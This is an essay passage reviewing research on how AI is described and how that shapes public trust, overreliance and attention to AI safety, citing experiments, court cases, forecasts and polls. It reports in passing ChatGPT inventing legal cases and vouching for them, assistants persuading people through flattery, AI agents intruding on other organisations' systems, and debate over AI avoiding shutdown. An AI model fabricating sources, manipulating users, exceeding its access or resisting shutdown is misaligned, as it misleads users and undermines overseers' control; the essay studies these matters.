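*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, by Allison Chen and colleagues, comes much closer to testing the effect of saying "it's only autocomplete". Participants were Americans without special knowledge of AI or computer science. Some watched a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Others watched videos presenting them as tools or as companions, and a control group watched no video.

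In the first experiment, 470 people rated how much language models had each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The machine video did not lower the average. Most people already thought language models had hardly any emotional capacities, so there was little room for lower ratings.

People who had watched the machine video had warmer feelings about language models than people who had seen no video (4.98 against 4.48), and were more confident that they could get the models to do what they wanted. Seeing a mind in the models was not linked to greater trust in them. People who had watched the companion video trusted the models' output less than people who had watched the tool video.

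Nine months later, Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment to measure people's behavior. They gave 604 new participants eight hard factual questions, such as whether divers can visit the sunken city of Port Royal, together with answers from a fictitious AI system called Theta. Half the answers were wrong and, independently, half contradicted themselves, for example by saying that diving was possible and then that it was completely banned.

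The videos made no overall difference to how often people gave the same answer as Theta, which was 75 per cent of the time after the machine video and 76 per cent with no video. But people who had seen the machine video agreed less often with self-contradictory answers, at 57 per cent compared with 62 per cent for participants as a whole.

This is some evidence that explaining the mechanism makes people read more carefully, but in this experiment it couldn't have made them much more accurate. Half the self-contradictory answers were correct. Suppose that someone accepts a fraction *a* of those answers, whether they are right or wrong. There are only two options per question, so rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one, and the share of questions they get right is:

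½ × *a* + ½ × (1 − *a*) = ½

They score 50 per cent no matter how suspicious they are. Outside the laboratory, a contradiction is more likely to signal an error, so suspicion should be more useful there. The video also explained much more than a slogan does, so someone who only hears "it's just autocomplete" may not learn what to look for.

Changing an AI's answers may work better than changing how it is introduced. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested different kinds of answers with 308 people. Adding an explanation made people rely on an answer more, whether it was right or wrong. But they relied less on wrong answers when the system provided sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

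### What people already believe

*From tools to thieves* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, collected about 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over roughly a year, including tools, thieves and genies. The metaphors became markedly warmer and more human-like over that time, and people who used such metaphors tended to trust AI more. This is a correlation, so people may have chosen these metaphors because they already used and liked AI.

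Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025) that people who knew less about AI were more open to using it, although they didn't think it was more capable or more ethical than other people did. The researchers suggest that this is because AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. Weizenbaum had hoped that explaining a program would make its magic crumble, and this finding suggests that an explanation might also make people less eager to use the program.

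Chen's machine video, however, made people feel better about language models. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a five-minute explanation may give people confidence without the knowledge that Tully and her colleagues measured. A short, friendly account of next-token prediction could even leave someone overconfident.

Morris (2026), in *VET*, argues that exaggerated media stories lead the public to trust AI too much and to expect it to improve too quickly. That is plausible, and the experiment on motives shows that a flattering description can raise trust. But the experiments on labels and human-like wording suggest that the effect of a description depends heavily on what the system is for.

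### Lawyers and programmers

In 2023 a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research in *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline, and cited court decisions that didn't exist. When he asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, it answered yes. Schwartz told the judge he had wrongly believed that ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

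Schwartz's mistake is the kind of case that best supports the autocomplete slogan. He believed, roughly, that ChatGPT looked things up, and that false belief led directly to his mistake. If someone had told him that it wrote whatever text seemed likely to come next, he would have had a reason to check a legal database.

But ignorance can't explain all the later cases. Lawyers kept filing invented citations after newspapers around the world reported the story. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions involving them, which listed several hundred by the end of 2025. Some of these lawyers must have known that chatbots make things up but didn't check, perhaps because they were in a hurry. The count doesn't show whether lawyers are becoming more careless, because many more of them now use AI and judges have started looking for the problem.

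Experts can also misjudge how much AI is helping them. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster. Afterwards they thought it had made them 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer with AI than without it.

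That slowdown is out of date. By February 2026, METR thought programmers were probably getting more of a speed-up from AI than a year earlier, but it couldn't measure the gain reliably, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. The more lasting result is that the programmers misjudged their own work. They never saw how long the same task would have taken them without AI, so they had nothing to check their impression against.

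*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI assistant's past accuracy affects how far people follow it. Participants answered difficult questions about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an assistant. In the first four discussions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth was used to measure how far participants would follow it after that experience.

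| | Assistant had been right every time | Assistant had been wrong every time |
|---|---|---|
| People saw the correct answer after each discussion | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| People did not see the correct answers | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

People couldn't tell a reliable assistant from one that had misled them four times in a row unless they were shown the correct answers. When they were, they learned quickly, mostly by losing trust in the bad assistant, since their trust usually started high. But an assistant that had been right four times could then persuade people to accept a false answer.

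In another of the experiments, AI advisers persuaded people 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent. The label alone doesn't explain this gap, because the human advisers were real people and may have argued less skilfully. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

Learning when an AI system is wrong therefore seems more useful for reducing overreliance on its factual claims than being told what kind of thing it is. Lawyers eventually learn of the system's errors, often from a judge, but someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain or a quarrel with their sister may never learn that the answer was wrong.

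### A warning above the conversation

A factual correction may not help people who rely on chatbots for company. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had killed himself that February after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. Other families brought similar lawsuits. The two companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

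The New York Times reported that Setzer knew he wasn't talking to a real person. Character.AI also displayed a reminder with its chats that "everything Characters say is made up!" This deflationary claim evidently didn't stop him from becoming attached, just as knowing that ELIZA was a program didn't stop people from confiding in it. His case shows that a company can't treat such a reminder as sufficient protection for a child, though one case can't show that reminders never help.

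Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, argue that AI safety researchers neglect threats to users' thinking and mental health. They searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. More than 2,000 were about safety, but only ten of those dealt with such threats. Two of the ten were about addiction, and none was about people losing their skills. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that researchers prefer to study harms they can recognise in a single piece of text, such as a slur, whereas dependence develops over many conversations.

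The figure overstates the neglect because it leaves out the conferences where psychologists and designers present research on how people use computers. Chen and Langer both published their experiments at one of these. But the researchers who train AI models are the ones who could change them, and they may not read that work.

### The costs of trusting too little

Overreliance is easier to document than underuse. A false citation in a legal filing leaves a court record, but if a doctor ignores a chatbot's correct diagnosis, there may be no sign of the mistake. Charlotin's database has no counterpart for lawyers who missed a real precedent that an AI system would have found. The larger number of known overreliance cases therefore doesn't show that people overtrust AI more often than they undertrust it.

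Experiments can count how often people rely on AI too little or too much, because the researchers know the right answers. In one experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people answered test questions with help from a small language model while researchers tracked their trust in it. When trust was low (below 5 on the scale), people failed to rely on the model 65.1 per cent of the time when they should have. When trust was high (above 8), they relied on it 56.4 per cent of the time when they shouldn't have.

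Outside the laboratory, distrust of AI may lead to deaths. Morris writes that self-driving cars have a better safety record than human drivers, and that public misunderstanding of this record has helped to slow their adoption. If both claims are true, some people have died in crashes that wider use would have prevented. But the safety figures come from Waymo, which operates self-driving cars, and regulation and infrastructure have also slowed adoption.

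It is harder to find a documented case of someone being harmed because they thought an AI system was too weak to be dangerous. A company might leave an AI agent unsupervised because its managers think the agent can't do much, but after an accident they would be more likely to blame a technical fault than their own low opinion of the agent. To identify that opinion as a cause, investigators would have to ask what the managers had believed beforehand.

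Some people trust AI too much and others too little, so any single message is likely to shift some people's trust in the wrong direction. "It's only autocomplete" might have saved Schwartz from his fine, but it would be bad advice for a doctor who already ignores good suggestions. *Adjust for Trust* tested a model that gave reasons for its answer when a user's trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. Errors from too little trust fell from 65.1 to 44.4 per cent, and errors from too much trust from 56.4 to 42.4 per cent. These figures are rough because each group had only 30 people, and a company that wanted to copy the method would first have to measure how much each customer trusted its product.

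## Whether low estimates of AI reduced attention to safety

Wiener and Bowman feared that people who think little of AI would fail to prepare for what it would do a few years later, which is a different mistake from trusting an existing chatbot too much or too little. For people to fail to prepare in this way, they have to underestimate AI, worry less about it as a result, and then give safety less time and money than they otherwise would.

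### What forecasters expected

In 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were experts in various fields and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do on difficult tests, and AI did better on all four than most participants expected.

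| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One surprise doesn't prove a forecaster wrong, since an event with a 2.3 per cent chance should happen about once in 43 tries. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence of error. If the four results were independent, their joint probability would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. The true odds were less extreme because better language models contributed to all four results, but the forecasts were still too low.

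The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the real figure was 0.01 million.

Later forecasts also underestimated AI. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, and that experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September.

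The largest forecasting error concerned unsolved problems. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a problem as important as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI apparently solved one of the seven in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also one of the seven, came in November, after his review. Experts had been very divided in a 2025 survey that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes. One quarter gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving such a problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 per cent.

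Todd is not a neutral judge, because he had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and people accused him of falling for company hype. But he reports his own failures, including the 7 per cent chance he gave AI of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Forecasters mainly underestimated what AI could do and how much AI companies would earn, and were much less wrong about how quickly AI would change the rest of the economy.

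None of this shows that slogans caused the errors. Todd blames two mistakes of his own. He wasn't sure that the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread small gains. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it takes as long to rise from 2 to 4 per cent as from 10 to 20, but the smaller rise looks like hardly any progress.

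Another reason for low estimates is professional habit. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, says that the field got a bad reputation for promising too much before the "AI winters", periods when interest and funding collapsed. Afterwards, researchers preferred rigorous results to predictions. Someone with that training could easily underestimate AI without believing that "it's just X".

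### Forecasts that were too high

People can evidently overrate one kind of AI while underrating another. The Stanford panel of 2016 was calm about superintelligence but expected self-driving transport to become commonplace soon. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road in 2020. It had none that year, and when it opened a small service in Austin in June 2025, each car had an employee in it.

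AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among five settled predictions. Three of the failed predictions were that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and that it would make radiologists obsolete. The site deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably more extreme than most, so the one-in-five success rate doesn't describe forecasts in general.

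The radiology forecast came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, reports that Hinton has admitted the mistake. The error is somewhat relevant to safety because Hinton later became one of the best-known people warning that AI could destroy humanity, and opponents can use it to discredit his warning. Bolt's article, published on the conservative site Townhall, has the words "what AI doomerism gets wrong" in its web address. But the claim that AI will replace a profession by a given year is quite different from the claim that people might lose control of AI.

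By Todd's account, company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly, and someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have forecast well. The scenario AI 2027 was also too fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. They were grading their own predictions, but they had little reason to invent a shortfall. An error of this size delays their scenario by a year or two, while the median answer about unsolved mathematics was off by 28 years, an error that would do far more damage to anyone's preparations.

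Some prominent sceptics have poor records as well. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics, and Todd reports that Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* examines a November 2024 talk in which Zitron, a widely cited critic of the industry, called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue then grew by 22 per cent in 2025 and 30 per cent in the first half of 2026. But Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising, so Zitron could still have been right about its AI.

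### Do people who expect less worry less?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that does science and engineering research better than the best human scientists.

| Statement (shortened) | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
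|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

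Safety researchers expected the most from existing methods and worried the most, as Wiener and Bowman would have predicted. But there were only about ten of them, and they presumably chose their job because they were already worried. The other two groups fit the pattern less well. People in industry were slightly less inclined than academics to call AGI too distant to worry about, but more inclined to call the risks overstated.

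The totals also show that many people didn't connect the two questions. 42 per cent thought AGI was too far away to worry about and 77 per cent thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, so at least 19 per cent agreed with both. They may have had other catastrophes in mind, such as criminals misusing today's systems.

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that its owners could always switch it off, and that the risks were overstated. They also tended to want AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The tool view is a low estimate of the machine's will, and someone can hold it even with a high estimate of what AI can do. Samuel held much the same view in 1960 while expecting computers to design their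 own successors.

Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent thought we could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But this is a correlation, and worried people have more reason to read about safety. The link is also sometimes weak. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, had a correlation of −0.23 with calling the risks overstated, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers.

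In a small experiment within Field's survey, participants read a short passage, in most cases a warning about the dangers of AI or of new technology, and then rated the statements again. Their answers barely changed. If ignorance were the main problem, reading an argument should have had more effect, although a few minutes may not be enough. Only about one in ten of the people Field invited took part, so the sample may not be representative.

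The AI Impacts surveys offer another way to check whether expecting more from AI makes people worry more about it. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covered 2,778 researchers and repeated nearly all the questions from 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in the fourteen months between the two surveys. The median date by which researchers gave even odds of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved 13 years closer, to 2047. Yet in both years the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

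Responses varied widely around the median. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave such an outcome at least a 10 per cent chance. Even if the probability stays the same, there can be reason for more concern if the danger is 13 years closer. The dates are also uncertain. The median was 2116 when the question was about machines taking over all occupations instead of all tasks, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job.

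Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected less from AI than the experts did and also saw less danger. They put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, against 3 per cent among AI experts. But individuals' accuracy on the first 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about long-term risk, so neither group can cite its short-term record as proof that it is right about extinction. Most of those questions were not about AI, so the result doesn't rule out a link between underrating AI in particular and dismissing its dangers.

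### Eight weeks of argument

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. It published the results in 2024. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is the journal version, published in *Risk Analysis*.

Participants estimated how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover. The median estimate was initially 25 per cent among worried participants and 0.1 per cent among sceptics. They read, wrote forecasts and argued for eight weeks, with the median sceptic spending 80 hours on the project. The final medians were 20 and 0.12 per cent. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle to agreement.

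Participants then looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might bring the two sides together. For each question, they said how either answer would change their estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and the researchers calculated how far apart a typical pair would be, on average, once they knew the answer. The best question they found was about capability, namely whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could operate on its own in the outside world, including avoiding attempts to shut it down. Knowing the answer would shrink the gap by only 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

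This study is the most direct measurement of the link that Wiener assumed, and it found that the link was very weak. Sceptics who learned by 2030 that they had underrated AI would mostly remain sceptics. But the study covers only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly, and staff at the foundation that paid for it helped pick the worried ones. It also doesn't rule out some effect from low estimates, because the two sides disagreed about how long it would take AI to far surpass people at everything. They also disagreed about whether AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

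These disputes arose from different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. Worried participants reasoned from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with sceptics giving a median chance of 30 per cent, and worried participants 40 per cent, that AI would do severe harm to humanity, including harms short of extinction.

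Some sceptics who gave low estimates of the risk were still concerned about it. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another wrote that a 1 per cent chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance. Attention to the danger also affected the estimates. Of six worried participants who lowered their figures, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started taking the danger seriously after GPT-4.

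### When attention rose

Public concern about AI rose when ChatGPT showed millions of people what language models could do, as it should have if low estimates of AI had been reducing attention to safety. But AI researchers' support for safety work had grown earlier.

| | 2016 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers who wanted society to give safety research more priority (AI Impacts) | 49% | – | 69% (summer) | 70% (October) |
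| Americans more concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | – | 37% | 38% (December) | 52% (August) |

The large rise in the share of researchers who wanted safety given more priority came before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The share was already high in 2016, considering that none of the 80 AI fellows in Etzioni's poll that year expected superintelligence within a decade. The question was whether safety deserved more priority than it had at the time, so if the field was already doing more by 2023, a steady 70 per cent could reflect growing support.

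Publications also grew early. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that the number of AI safety papers published each year rose by 315 per cent between 2017 and 2022, though they still made up about 2 per cent of AI research. Chalkidis and Søgaard's count for 2025 can't be added to this series because it uses a different definition and a different set of papers.

Private money also came before ChatGPT, including the $200 million that Bowman had noticed by 2021. Large sums from governments came afterwards. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, which later became the AI Security Institute. The government presented the money as a way to help Britain compete in AI and to make AI safe, so the funding was partly a response to commercial opportunity.

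The 14-point rise in concern that Pew found over eight months fits the idea that people worry more when they see what AI can do. But during those months, GPT-4 was released, newspapers wrote about AI constantly, and hundreds of scientists and executives signed the statement on extinction. Pew also asked Americans how they felt about AI's growing role in daily life, so their answers could reflect fears about jobs or privacy as much as a higher estimate of AI's abilities.

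### The polls of autumn 2026

Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five polls and prints their exact questions.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | What the pollster counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | AI is moving too quickly | 59% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | Companies should slow down or stop | 55% |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | Companies should slow down or stop "until their safety can be evaluated" | 77% |
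| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |

CBS and Quinnipiac asked about the same thing just over a week apart, but their results differed by 22 points. Quinnipiac's answer option included a good reason for slowing down, which probably explains much of the gap. Fox and The Economist used similar wording and both polled registered voters, so the 12-point difference between January and October is better evidence that concern grew, though the pollsters used different methods.

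In between, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' computer systems. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". On 9 September, Chivers (2026) reported in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that an Anthropic researcher had quit, warning about the rush towards superintelligence. The next day, Chivers wrote in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who had led the 2017 work on training software from people's comparisons, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development.

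The autumn polls followed within weeks, so they can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the intrusions or people's own experience with AI. Warnings can have some influence, since headlines about extinction raised readers' ratings of AI's power to cause a catastrophe in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment. Politics matters too, as AP-NORC found that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, and Democratic candidates had been attacking President Trump for refusing to regulate it. The whole gap probably doesn't come from Republicans having a lower opinion of the technology.

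High expectations and worry often went together. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans were optimistic about AI's scientific advances but concerned that it might take jobs. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* found that foreign policy experts disagreed about almost everything, including how capable the best AI would be by 2035, but nearly all of them thought governments were failing to keep up.

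### High estimates and little action

The people with the highest estimates of AI are mostly the ones building it, and they haven't stopped. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured slower development but doubted that countries could agree on it. *Pacing the Frontier* describes the obstacle as "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". A company that believes AI is dangerous may still expect a less careful rival to take its place if it pauses.

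Governments reason in the same way. Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown in September 2026 on the grounds that "whoever wins AI, wins", a very different view of AI from "it's just autocomplete". According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China called the proposal a Cold War tactic.

Researchers outside the companies can also expect a great deal from AI without changing what they do. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, written by an academic, describes colleagues who say that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, "but otherwise seem to live their lives as before". That is an impression from conversations. But *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, many of them at the companies trying to automate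 AI research, and 20 named that automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics among them were more doubtful that it would lead to explosive growth. By November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026).

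Lobbying can defeat a safety law whatever people believe about AI. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His stated reason was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, so his objection did not depend on a low estimate of AI.

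Some of the bill's opponents did think the danger was small. One of them, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero, according to Field. But Meta also let anyone download its models and feared being held responsible for what people did with them, so it had good reason to fight the bill regardless of LeCun's view of the danger.
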